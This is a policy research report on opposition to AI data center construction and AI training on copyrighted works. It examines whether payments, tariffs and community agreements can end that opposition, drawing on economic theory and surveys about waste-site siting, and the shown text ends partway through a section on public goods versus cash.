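# Buying off local, ratepayer and rights-holder opposition to the AI buildout

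## Who objects to AI construction and what they are offered

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Technology companies are building them across the United States on a far larger scale than earlier data centers, and many people who live near the sites or pay electricity bills in the same region want the construction to stop. Authors, artists and publishers separately object to AI companies using their work to train models. Developers, utilities and governments have answered much of this opposition with concessions, meaning anything of value they give to objectors or their governments, such as tax payments, recreation centers, special electricity rates, checks to households and licence fees. The concessions matter beyond the towns that receive them because some people hope the opposition will slow the most capable AI, while others think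 a fairly modest amount of money will end it.

### What an AI data center needs

AI data centers need electricity above all. A rack, the cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds a data center's computers, ordinarily draws about 10 kilowatts. A rack packed with 72 of Nvidia's AI chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI. A few thousand such racks need hundreds of megawatts, and the largest sites need a gigawatt or more. One gigawatt is roughly Seattle's average demand. All American data centers together used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, over 4% of national consumption, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*. Epoch AI projected that AI sites alone would need 20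 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027.

Data centers need water because the electricity that powers their chips turns into heat. A liquid coolant carries the heat out of the racks, and the site then has to release it outdoors. Some sites evaporate water in a cooling tower, which uses the water up. Others blow outside air over refrigerator coils and can reuse much more of their water. So a developer who promises to use less water is often promising a different cooling design. Data centers use little water nationally. Epoch AI estimates that those in the US directly used 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, compared with about 36.5 trillion for agriculture. But the national comparison does little to reassure a town worried about its own wells.

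An older data center might have filled one city building of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet, while new ones can cover millions of square feet on hundreds or even thousands of acres (Fortune, 2026). The new ones can go almost anywhere that has power. A signal takes about 12 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, and a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer, so distance from users hardly matters. A developer refused in one county can therefore look for a site in another.

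Only some of this construction serves frontier AI, which here means the most capable general AI models of the day and the computing that trains and runs them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train such models has grown about fivefold a year.

### Who can say no

A developer needs several permissions from different bodies. A zoning board, or a town or county council, decides what owners may build on their land. A council can also pass a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving or building data centers. More than 100 communities had done so by March 2026, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In some places, voters decide. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that data centers were on ballots in thirteen states in November 2026 and lost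 almost everywhere.

State utility commissions regulate what power companies charge and how they divide the cost of new plants and lines among their customers. In Georgia, voters elect the commissioners, so angry ratepayers can vote them out. Governors and state agencies control other permits. New York has imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for the largest facilities, and in August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026).

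Neighbors can sue to stop a project, but developers can also sue to revive one. In Saline Township, Michigan, local officials voted to reject a site that OpenAI and Oracle backed. The developers sued the township of 3,000 people, and the settlement let the project go ahead. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) cite the case as evidence that well-funded projects at an advanced stage can overcome local opposition. They add that the Trump administration has signaled that it is willing to override state objections and use federal land.

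### Neighbors, ratepayers and rights holders

Neighbors live close enough to a site to hear it, see it or share its water. Developers usually offer them a community benefits agreement (CBA), a contract in which the developer promises payments or certain conduct to a local government or to community groups. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) lists some unusual payments, including an animal shelter in Texas, $50,000 bonuses for teachers in Louisiana, and a proposed $10,000 for every household in a Pennsylvania township, which some residents have called a bribe.

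Ratepayers are the customers who pay a utility's regulated charges, and they may live far from any data center. Many regulated utilities profit by building plants and lines and passing the cost on to customers with a markup (Fortune, 2026). A very large new customer therefore benefits the utility, even if other customers' bills rise. The usual concession is a large-load tariff, a regulated set of prices and contract terms for very large electricity users, meant to keep the cost of serving them off other customers' bills. The White House has also made a deal with major technology companies that aims to protect consumers from rising electricity costs (Tran, 2026).

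Rights holders own the copyright in works that companies used to train AI models. They take their objections to court rather than to zoning boards, because they are not opposing a particular data centre. This report includes them because their lawsuits could in principle make frontier AI more expensive or restrict what goes into it, and because AI companies have responded to them with money too, through licence fees or class settlements. A class settlement is a court-approved deal that ends a suit for everyone in a defined group who does not opt out.

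| Group | What they stand to lose | Where they can press the complaint | Usual concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | Quiet, water, open land, perhaps the value of a home | Zoning board, council, local ballot, court | Community benefits agreement, taxes, cash, design changes |
| Ratepayers | Money, through higher electricity bills | Utility commission, state elections | Large-load tariff, promises to pay for new power |
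| Rights holders | Income from their works and control over them | Court | Licence fee, class settlement |

A concession to one group does little for the others. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* points out that when a data center connects to the grid in one town, bills can rise for every customer in the service region. The host town may get a new swimming pool from the deal, but ratepayers two counties away don't, and they have no vote on the town's zoning.

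Many objectors also fall outside all three rows of the table, at least for now. Fortune (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans know for sure that there is a data center near their home, while over 70% told Gallup they would oppose one nearby. Most of these opponents don't have a data center nearby, so developers have had no reason to offer them anything as neighbors.

### The hope and the reply to it

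In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers. Sanders's office said it "would slow down the development of AI to give democracy a chance". Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that data centers give ordinary people a kind of veto over AI that they never had over globalization. AI does its work digitally, but it depends on data centers, which need permission to be built.

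Thompson does not want them to use it. In their summary of his columns, Thompson and Sharp say the only remedy that will work is "simply paying them off". ChinaTalk's *Blaming China for Datacenter NIMBYism Is Cope* says money can solve nearly all of the problem and quotes Thompson's figures. A developer had planned a 1.6-gigawatt data center for DeForest, a Wisconsin village of about 11,500 people. Thompson estimates that such a site could bring its operator around $3 billion a year. Paying every resident $10,000 a year would cost $115 million, or 3.8% of that revenue. The developer had offered commitments worth $50 million.

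These sums show what the industry could afford, but not what the village would have accepted, which Thompson presents as a bet. Whether such offers would work depends on how many objections are compensable grievances, which money or a design change could in principle satisfy, such as a higher electricity bill. A non-compensable grievance is one that its holder will not trade for money, such as opposition to AI itself or to having no say in what happens to one's town.

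Opponents of data centers include people worried about local costs and people worried about AI itself. For *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 Americans in May 2026 what they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. On a checklist, 58.8% ticked higher energy or water prices, 43.7% job losses from AI or automation, and 36.5% AI changing society for the worse. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but thinks the case against data centers is mostly mistaken, draws the opposite lesson from another poll. When people could explain their opposition in their own words, very few raised the risks that concern AI safety researchers. The two results are compatible, because a checklist reminds people of worries they would not have brought up themselves, and losing a job to AI is a different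 fear from losing control of it. But not everyone who dislikes data centers opposes frontier AI.

Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* combines the two kinds of grievance. It would allow construction to resume only after Congress passed laws setting a long list of conditions, including that new data centers not raise consumers' bills, that affected communities have the power to reject them, and that the federal government review AI products before their release. A developer could meet the condition on bills by paying, but no payment to a town or a ratepayer would meet the condition on federal review.

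The question is whether this opposition can still limit the growth of frontier AI after the objectors have been offered payment. The counter-claim is that it cannot, because the objectors can be bought off cheaply and their coalition dissolves once somebody pays them.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

People on both sides tend to conflate four events that can each happen without the others: a project wins approval, objectors change their minds, the coalition disbands, and frontier AI computing keeps growing.

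Approval is the easiest outcome to observe and perhaps the least informative. The Saline project is under construction after a lawsuit and a settlement, so its approval doesn't show that residents came to like it. Defeats are just as hard to interpret. Schneier and Sanders argue that campaigns work best against speculative, early-stage proposals, many of which would never have been built anyway.

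Researchers can only find out whether objectors changed their minds by asking them, ideally the same people before and after a real offer. A resident can cash a check and still oppose the data center. Others may give up because they think they have lost, which looks much like consent from outside.

The coalition consists of organizations, candidates and votes, and it can survive the loss of any one member. Techstrong.it reports that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March 2026. Local officials and others interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) said that residents used to complain about noise, air pollution or closeness to homes, but that over the previous six to twelve months this had broadened into blanket opposition unrelated to any specific project. If that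 is typical, agreements about noise will reduce opposition less than they once did.

Of the four, only the growth of frontier computing bears directly on a lasting brake. Opposition stalled or blocked at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Spotlight PA (2026), but "stalled" can mean a delay of weeks, and a blocked project can move. According to ChinaTalk, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta plan to spend $725 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets, mainly data centers, chips and power equipment. Masley argues that local refusals mostly shift the sites that run models for customers, while frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no block that has affected any of them. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10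 hours, even if nobody rebuilt the lost sites elsewhere.

### What would count as evidence

If the counter-claim is right, communities with a generous offer will approve data centers more often than similar communities without one, and polls will show less opposition after the offer. Ratepayer groups will stop objecting once a tariff protects their bills, rights holders who settle will stop suing, and councils will let their moratoria lapse. The price also has to stay small compared with the cost of the projects.

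Several findings would count against the idea that developers can buy off opposition. Residents might turn down large sums, or become more hostile because someone offered them. Groups that won protection on electricity bills might stay together and start campaigning on jobs or AI safety. Statewide bans might pass on the votes of people who live nowhere near a site and whom no developer thought to pay. A stubborn minority could also matter, because a few people are enough to bring a lawsuit. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that among people who did not already favor a local data center, the median price of support was $10,000, but 22% would not accept less than $1 million. A developer could ignore that 22% when it needs only a majority on a council, but not when some of them can sue.

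Continued growth in frontier computing is consistent with the counter-claim but does not establish it, because growth would also continue if Masley were right and local opposition had never constrained frontier training. In that case, the concessions gained the companies little beyond convenience and goodwill. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing places where developers paid with places where they did not, and checking whether any refusal deprived a frontier developer of computing power it could not find elsewhere. Masley says the clearest proof against him would be a backlash that grew into a national moratorium with strict export controls, since developers could not then move to another county.

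## Why payment might or might not end opposition

The theoretical case for paying objectors starts with Ronald Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost", which discusses a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's crops. Suppose the cattle earn the rancher $100 and destroy $60 worth of crops. If the farmer has a legal right to keep them out, the rancher can offer $80 to let them in, and both come out ahead. If the rancher has the right to let them roam, the farmer won't pay more than $60 to stop them, and the rancher won't take less than $100. The cattle stay either way, and the law only determines who bears the loss. George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem. It assumes costless bargaining and perfect information, as the introduction to *Coase excerpts from Problem of Social Cost* explains. Real bargaining is rarely free, and Coase concluded that its costs explain why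 particular institutions exist.

The policy scholar Michael O'Hare applied similar reasoning to unwanted buildings in *Not On My Block You Don't* (1977). A power plant or waste site may bring small benefits to a whole region while badly hurting a few neighbors. The neighbors can organize easily and have good reason to fight, while most of the beneficiaries barely notice their gain. If nobody covers the neighbors' losses, they will block the project, and so will the neighbors of every other proposed site, even if the project is worth building. O'Hare proposed an auction in which communities would name the payment they wanted for taking the facility.

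O'Hare later developed the idea with Lawrence Bacow and Debra Sanderson in *Facility Siting and Public Opposition*, a book mostly about developers and their near neighbors. That seriously limits its use when the opponents include ratepayers two counties away and people who fear AI itself.

The theory also leaves open who ought to pay. Resources' *Compensating the Losers* points out that a cost-benefit test shows only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, not whether they should. In 1986 Robert Cameron Mitchell and Richard Carson proposed giving communities a right to refuse hazardous waste sites, so that developers would have to buy their consent. American towns have a weaker right, because a developer can sue after a town votes no, as one did in Saline Township.

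### The condition for a deal

Let *G* be what the developer gains by building at this site, let *a* be each objector's willingness to accept (the smallest payment for which that person would agree to bear the harm), and let *B* be the cost of bargaining. If the developer needs the consent of *n* objectors, a deal is possible when

*G* > *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ + *B*

A refused developer can go elsewhere, so *G* is only the advantage of this site over the next best one, and a single town can't extract very much by holding out. If refusals spread and alternatives run out, *G* rises at every remaining site, and developers can afford to offer more as opposition gets stronger.

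How much a developer must pay depends on whose consent it needs. Suppose 1,000 residents who don't already favor a data center have the same prices as those in the University of Virginia survey, where the median was $10,000 and 22% of people were above $1 million. Getting everyone's consent would cost more than $220 million for the most expensive 220 people alone. But half of the residents would accept $10,000 or less, so winning over 500 of them would cost at most $5 million. If the developer had to pay everyone the same amount, it could win over that half by giving all 1,000 residents $10,000 each, for a total of $10 million. The survey question was hypothetical, and people may respond differently to a real offer. Still, getting everyone's consent costs so much more than getting half of the residents to agree that the rule for blocking a project may matter more than the average resident's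 price.

### Holdouts and secrecy

When a developer needs several people to agree, each of them can wait for the others to sign and then ask for most of what is left. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who spent about ten days interviewing people in Wisconsin and Michigan, described a version of this to Silver (2026) in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*. She said that once farmers learn a data center is buying their land, they want to add another zero to the price.

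Developers looked at several towns at once and asked which would provide subsidies or roads. They used nondisclosure agreements that stopped the towns from sharing information. The towns were competing over what to give the developer, whereas in O'Hare's auction communities name the payment they want from the developer.

The secrecy may have held down the price of land, but it made consent harder to get. Officials who had signed nondisclosure agreements could not answer rumors on Facebook, and residents concluded that their council had sold them out. Even strong supporters of data centers told Sun that they regretted the agreements, and Microsoft has stopped using them.

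### People the deal leaves out

Payments to a town can miss the people a project harms. *Fair Compensation and the Boomtown Problem* (O'Hare and Sanderson, 1977) examines aid to towns that grow suddenly around a new development. It concludes that the usual subsidies reward people who were not injured and miss many who were, because planners carelessly identify a community with whoever lives there at a given time. A ChinaTalk reader raised the same problem with Ben Thompson's proposed annual checks for residents, asking whether the money should go to a house's owner, its renter or both. An owner who sells soon after a project is announced may get a lower price and never receive a check, while the buyer gets both the cheaper house and the payments.

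Many opponents live nowhere near a site. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports an April 2026 Pew Research Center poll, which found that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on Americans' views of them. If so, satisfying every neighbor would win over only a small share of opponents. Another ChinaTalk reader doubted for this reason that village payments would stop a state-level movement.

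### Promises that people don't believe

Residents discount a promise by the chance that the developer will break it. Someone who thinks a promised $10,000 has a one-in-five chance of arriving values it at about $2,000. To make the offer worth $10,000 to that person, the developer would have to promise $50,000, which may sound even less believable. In *No Data Centers in My Backyard*, Sun reports hearing "I don't believe them" about cooling systems, tax payments and jobs. Earlier industrial projects give residents reasons for doubt. Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer, promised Wisconsin 13,000 jobs in return for public support and produced about 1,000, according to Gradient Flow's *Why Data Centers Became the Face of the AI Backlash*. In Janesville, residents remember a General Motors plant that closed and left an estimated $30 million in contamination.

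Developers can address distrust. Thompson's proposal, quoted in Daring Fireball's *AI Data Centers Are Deeply Unpopular, Across the Political Spectrum* (2026), is appealing partly because residents can see a check in the mailbox, whereas "amorphous tax benefits" depend on how the local government spends them. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) suggests finding credible independent groups to track whether companies keep their commitments. Paying in advance would also work, but the developer would then have to trust the town to keep its side of the deal.

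### Why groups form and fall apart

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a shared interest often fail to act on it. Everyone gets the benefit of a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake are more likely to act. Large groups usually have to offer participants something that bystanders don't get.

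Neighbors of a data center fit the small-group case well, but ratepayers hardly do, since a household that loses a few dollars a month has little reason to sit through a utility commission hearing. On Olson's account, a developer could therefore break up a coalition quite cheaply. The residents with the most to lose probably do most of the organizing, and if they settle, the larger and less committed group may give up without being paid.

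The events of early 2026 don't fit this account very neatly, because the number of opposition groups more than doubled in about three months. Masley suggests that joining in the hatred of data centers might just be fun, which could be part of the explanation. If people enjoy campaigning together, they get a reward that bystanders miss, which is what Olson thought large groups needed to organize. A lower electricity bill doesn't replace that enjoyment.

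### Values people refuse to price

For some objectors, no value of *a* exists. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) used the term "protected values" for things people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. One person with such a value makes a deal impossible if the developer needs everybody's consent, but a developer that needs only a majority can ignore such people until there are enough of them to block the project.

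People can take offense when an official even considers trading something sacred for money, which Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) called a taboo trade-off. Their participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for an operation to save a boy's life and spending the money on other hospital needs. They thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated at length, even when he chose to save the boy. A council member who spends months negotiating the price of a town's consent may provoke the same reaction, however good the terms.

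Some refusals may not be final. Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that people often relaxed their protected values when they considered cases where the harm was very small or very unlikely. A resident who tells a pollster that no sum would be enough may mean it, or may not have considered a quiet data center two miles away.

### When the offer makes things worse

The inequality treats each person's price as fixed before the developer makes an offer, but the offer also gives residents information. If a company volunteers $10,000 per household, a resident may reasonably wonder what it knows about the noise or the air. The Dish's *Negotiating With NIMBY* (2013) quotes O'Hare's caricature of how an offer can sound: "How much do we have to pay you to give your children cancer?"

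People can also take the offer as an insult even if they believe the site is safe. In Wisconsin and Michigan, Sun found that bigger offers sometimes made people more suspicious, because they thought somebody was bribing them. In both cases *a* rises with the size of the offer, so the developer can raise its bid without getting any closer to a deal. Economists call the resulting fall in willingness to accept a facility "crowding out", and researchers have measured it around nuclear waste sites.

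O'Hare's remedy was to compensate communities indirectly, in ways that build on their pride in the facility. ChinaTalk's suggestions are similar. Doubling DeForest's $45 million school budget would take about 1.5% of the revenue Thompson projected for the data center there, and a record-sized set of pickleball courts would cost about $100 million. School funding gives residents a respectable reason to accept the data center, but it may also look like a bribe, particularly if the company announces it a week before the vote.

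### Which objections money can meet

The table sorts the common objections by whether a payment or a design change could satisfy them, assuming the objector is sincere and believes the developer.

| Objection | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Compensable | The loss is money, so a tariff or rebate can return it |
| Property value | Compensable | The developer can guarantee a sale price or pay the difference |
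| Noise | Compensable | Quieter equipment or more distance can remove most of it, and the developer can buy the nearest homes |
| Water | Partly compensable | Another cooling design uses less, but money can't quickly refill a shared aquifer |
| Pollution | Partly compensable | Cleaner power reduces it, but payment doesn't undo an illness and parents may refuse to price one |
| Lack of say | Non-compensable | Only a real power to refuse would answer it |
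| Job loss from AI | Partly compensable | Insurance can replace wages, but no single developer can cover everyone affected, and people value work for more than pay |
| Danger from AI | Non-compensable | The danger is the same after the payment as before |

In *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, proposes something like the guarantee on house prices. A developer could give homeowners a put option, the right to sell at a price fixed in advance. This would cost the developer almost nothing unless the data center lowered house prices, in which case the owners could recover their losses.

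Lack of say is the hardest row to classify. A town could resolve this grievance with a binding referendum, which costs little to hold, but the developer would then risk losing the vote, which is the risk it was paying to avoid. Sun attributes the grievance to *thymos*, the Greek word Francis Fukuyama uses for the desire to be recognized as a person of worth. On that view, a private deal harms residents even if it leaves them richer, because it implies that nobody needed to ask them.

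### A coalition of 100

Suppose 100 residents oppose a data center in a town where 51 objectors can block it. Some have only compensable grievances, such as bills and noise. Others have only non-compensable ones, and the rest have both kinds and will keep objecting until both are met. The developer offers to meet every compensable grievance in full, and needs to win over 50 residents to break the blocking majority.

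| Case | Only compensable | Both kinds | Only non-compensable | Who drops out | Still opposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 15 | All 60 | 40 | Majority broken |
| B | 45 | 30 | 25 | All 45 | 55 | Project blocked |
| C | 60 | 25 | 15 | 48, because 12 take offense at the offer | 52 | Project blocked |
| D | 45 | 30 | 25 | 45, plus 10 of the mixed group who lose interest | 45 | Majority broken |

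In case A the developer wins, although 40 people still object, including 15 who could never have taken the money. In case B it loses, and a larger payment wouldn't help. Three-quarters of the residents in case B have a grievance that money can meet, but 30 of those 75 also object to something else. Predicting the result requires knowing how many people have *only* grievances that money can meet, and a poll that lists the most common complaints doesn't measure that.

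Case C has the same residents as case A, but twelve who feel insulted, or twelve who don't believe the promise, are enough to change the outcome. Case D has the same residents as case B, but once their bills are safe, ten of the mixed group no longer care enough to spend an evening at the town hall. They still dislike the project and would tell a pollster so. I suspect this is the most common way for payment to work, but the example can't show how often it happens.

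The result depends on the decision rule. If one determined resident can hold up the project in court, case A is also a defeat for the developer, or at least a long delay. If a council of seven decides, the developer needs four votes and may not have to pay residents at all.

The people who stay opposed don't necessarily want to slow AI either. Activists in the Midwest mostly told Sun that local officials had sold out to a corporation, and said little about the technology unless asked. The 55 holdouts in case B could block a data center in their own town and be content to see it built in Ohio.

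### Dissolve or harden

Few writers on AI strategy predict outright that the opposition will end. Those who come closest, such as Thompson and ChinaTalk, expect it to end once somebody pays. Daring Fireball called the plan for annual checks "unusual, but not ridiculous". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *NIMBYism as an AI Governance Tool* thought strict land-use rules would fail to slow AI because demand for data centers is so high that AI companies would just pay more.

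Masley offers the best evidence for this camp, although he doesn't predict that the opposition will go away. He thinks people object to data centers because of what they have read about water, power and pollution. When Gallup asked opponents to give reasons in their own words, at least three-quarters didn't mention AI. Americans also like Amazon's warehouses, which would be odd if they opposed data centers to punish big technology companies. If he is right, most of the grievances can be compensated, and some could be resolved with better information alone.

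Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that people dislike AI, big technology companies, big money and new construction, and then settle on water or noise as a reason. He notes that support for data centers has fallen below support for coal plants, which kill people nearby, and that persuasion raises support by only a few percentage points. He would still fix electricity prices and noise, but doubts that doing so would matter much. The coal comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who wrongly believe that a data center will drain their wells would give the same answers.

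A better test would be to fix a problem credibly and see whether support rises. Masley thought a survey showed support jumping 31 points after voters learned that a data center would recycle its water. He withdrew the point when a reader explained that 31% of respondents had become more supportive, which doesn't show how much overall support rose.

Others expect the opposition to harden because AI itself will give people more to object to. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) forecast in May that hostility would grow, although the magazine considers the local harms limited. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the land-use fights as a proxy for anxiety about jobs and daily life. Andy Hall, a Stanford professor quoted by Axios, expects a "real populist backlash" if unemployment moves by two percentage points and people blame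 AI. The technology newsletter Platformer acknowledges that companies are covering electricity costs and funding a $500 million effort that will test wage insurance, but argues that the harms are growing faster than the plans to address them. In the example, case A could turn into case B while the developer is still paying.

Opposition might also affect AI even if it doesn't last long. Karpf argues in *The Data Center Bankshot* that the AI industry depends on investors who believe that its future is inevitable and close. In this account, local fights slow construction, the delay damages that belief, and the investment bubble bursts. Governments would then find it easier to regulate companies that had lost much of their power. A town that settled after two years of opposition would already have contributed to the delay. The argument assumes that there is a bubble and that the delays are big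 enough for investors to notice, which is doubtful if developers quickly find other sites for refused projects.

Schneier and Sanders also treat data center fights as a starting point, and want the movement to go on to taxes on AI computing and publicly controlled AI. Masley worries that it will stop well before then. Voters may see a politician who supports a moratorium as tough on AI and feel that the problem has been dealt with, so a later bill to regulate frontier models would seem unnecessary. In that case the moratorium would weaken opposition as a concession would, without the companies having paid for it.

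## Surveys and votes on hazardous waste sites

The best-known evidence that an offer of money can make people less willing to accept a hazardous waste site comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village of about 2,000 people. In the early 1990s the nuclear industry was considering burying low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste in a mountain there, the Wellenberg. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 people in the region in spring 1993 and published the results in 1997 as "The Cost of Price Incentives" in the *American Economic Review*.

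### The Wolfenschiessen survey

Interviewers first asked people whether they would permit a waste repository in their own community, without mentioning money. Of the 305 respondents, 50.8% (155) said yes, 44.9% (137) said no and 4.3% (13) didn't care. The interviewers then asked again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum. Acceptance fell to 24.6% (75), so at least 80 people, more than half of those who had first said yes, no longer accepted the repository when offered payment.

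Each person heard one of three sums. If they refused, the interviewer raised the offer.

| Yearly payment per person | People who heard it | Raised offer after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 francs ($2,175) | 117 | 3,750 francs ($3,263) |
| 5,000 francs ($4,350) | 102 | 7,500 francs ($6,525) |
| 7,500 francs ($6,525) | 86 | 10,000 francs ($8,700) |

The size of the first offer had no significant effect on acceptance, and only one of the people who refused it accepted a higher one. The offers were large for the respondents, whose median household income was 5,250 francs a month. Adjusted for US inflation, the middle Swiss offer is worth about as much as the $10,000 a year that Ben Thompson suggested for each resident of DeForest.

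Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found a smaller drop in acceptance, from 41.0% to 27.4%, in a second survey of 206 residents, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 206, so a few respondents probably gave no usable answer, but that could hardly explain a drop of almost 14 points.

A weakness of the design is that the same people answered both questions, always the unpaid one first. Someone who has just told an interviewer that they would accept nuclear waste for the good of the country may then refuse payment to avoid looking as though they can be bought. Having refused once, they may also refuse the higher offer to be consistent. Asking the paid question of people who had never heard the unpaid one would be a cleaner test.

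### Insult or warning

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the drop as crowding out. Many residents were willing to host the repository because they thought it was their duty as citizens, and the offer of money weakened that motive. But residents might also have taken the money as a sign that the repository was more dangerous than they had thought. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested this by asking whether people saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk, and only about 6% did. The flat response to the three sums is also some evidence against the risk explanation, since a larger payment should have suggested a greater danger. But a larger payment is also more attractive, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

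The direct question isn't conclusive either, because people don't always know what has influenced them. Relias Media's *High pay* describes an experiment in which people read about a medical study that stimulated the brain with magnetic pulses (TMS). One group read that volunteers would get $25 and the other $1,000, and the $1,000 group rated the procedure as significantly riskier. *When Money Talks*, by Leuker and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,372 people about an imaginary Ebola vaccine trial, in which some respondents also took very high pay as a sign of danger.

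Friedel Bolle and Philipp Otto suggest another possibility in *A Price Is a Signal*, that people treat the price as an estimate of how much their contribution is worth. A villager who believed she was doing her country a great service thinks less of it when she learns that parliament values it at 2,500 francs. Someone who had thought the service was worth very little might become more willing to provide it after hearing the same figure.

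A developer would need to know which explanation is right. If residents read the offer as a warning, independent evidence about safety could reassure them. If they feel insulted, such evidence won't help, and the developer has to change the form of the payment or the way it makes the offer.

Payment can also crowd out a sense of civic duty only where people feel one. Almost 90% of respondents in a recent Swiss survey agreed that Switzerland must dispose of its nuclear waste within its own borders, according to The Swiss Times' *68 percent of those affected accept deep geological repository in Stadel ZH*. Few Americans feel a comparable duty to host a data center for Meta. Most of the people a data center developer wants to win over already oppose the project, so they have no public-spirited support to withdraw. An offer could still alarm them or make them angrier, but the Swiss crowding-out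 result, in which willing people became unwilling, probably overstates what would happen in an American township.

The wider research on incentives doesn't support a general rule that money backfires. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveys 50 experiments and finds that payment often weakens people's altruism or sense of duty, but that payment and these motives can also strengthen each other.

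### What the village did when it voted

Wolfenschiessen's residents voted on the project in 1994, after the survey, and approved it with payments to the municipality on offer. A developer relying on the survey would have expected them to reject it.

The survey differed from the vote in several ways. Interviewers described a personal check, but the real money would have gone to the municipality. Respondents had a few seconds to react to an idea they hadn't considered, while voters had months to argue about it with their neighbors. Because the offer was hypothetical, respondents could also feel good about refusing 10,000 francs without losing any money, or accept without having to live next to the waste. The survey is therefore decent evidence of how people react when they first hear an offer of cash, but weak evidence of how a town will vote after a long negotiation.

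Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Reiner Eichenberger discussed this kind of reversal in "The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard" (1996). The title refers to Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Visit*, in which a rich woman offers her impoverished home town a fortune to kill the man who wronged her. The townspeople refuse indignantly, then start buying things on credit and eventually kill him. Frey and his coauthors argue that open payment has a moral cost because it looks like a bribe and displaces public spirit. The play suggests that this cost can fade. In the earlier example of 100 residents, some of the twelve who take offense in case C may come to support the site again.

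The repository project still failed because it also needed the consent of the canton of Nidwalden, where about 52% of voters rejected it in 1995. In 2002 more than 57% rejected an exploratory tunnel. Most of these voters lived outside the village, so the main deal did not cover them. Many opponents of data centers are in the same position.

The Swiss government then removed the cantons' veto and started a new search. In 2022 Nagra, the national waste agency, chose a site in the region of Nördlich Lägern, with the entrance at Stadel near Zurich. The Swiss Times puts acceptance among those affected at 68%, and Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* gives 66% for the whole country. Nagra commissioned the survey, so the results call for some caution, but acceptance was higher than the 51% Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found when they offered no payment. In gfs.bern's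 *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% agree with a reward for the region as long as it is not excessive. This doesn't contradict the refusals of personal cash in 1993, because the respondents were judging what is fair to a region, and most of them live elsewhere.

### When money makes no difference

American surveys more often find that payment has no effect on opposition than that it increases it. For *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about the planned repository at Yucca Mountain, along with 1,201 people nationwide. The prospect of rebates of up to $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition in Nevada. Nevadans' views of how serious the risk was to future generations, and their trust in the Department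 of Energy to run the site safely, did predict their answers. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested strict federal standards and local control over operations, which address those worries directly.

Oberholzer-Gee and Kunreuther (1999) studied a search for a radioactive waste site in Pennsylvania. The developer offered jobs, cash and guaranteed house prices to any township that volunteered, but none did. They asked 509 township supervisors how they would vote and how many of their residents they thought would be in favor, then asked about an offer with three times as much cash. For a given level of expected public support, tripling the cash lowered a supervisor's willingness to vote yes by 11 percentage points. But supervisors also expected the bigger offer to win over more residents, and they were more willing to support a project they thought was popular, so the 11-point drop leaves out the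 support that the extra cash gained in this way.

The kind of facility also seems to matter. Jenkins-Smith and Kunreuther (2001) asked Americans about several unwanted facilities and found that community benefits raised support for a landfill or a prison much more readily than for a nuclear waste repository. A data center is physically more like the landfill. It can be loud and ugly, but it doesn't need to be guarded for 10,000 years. If residents judge it by these physical effects, payment should work better than it did in Nevada.

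### A school or a check

According to economic theory, people should prefer cash to a public facility that costs the same, because they can spend cash on whatever they want. In their 2002 article "Compensating for Public Harms: Why Public Goods Are Preferred to Money", Carol Mansfield, George Van Houtven and Joel Huber tested this with surveys about unwanted facilities.

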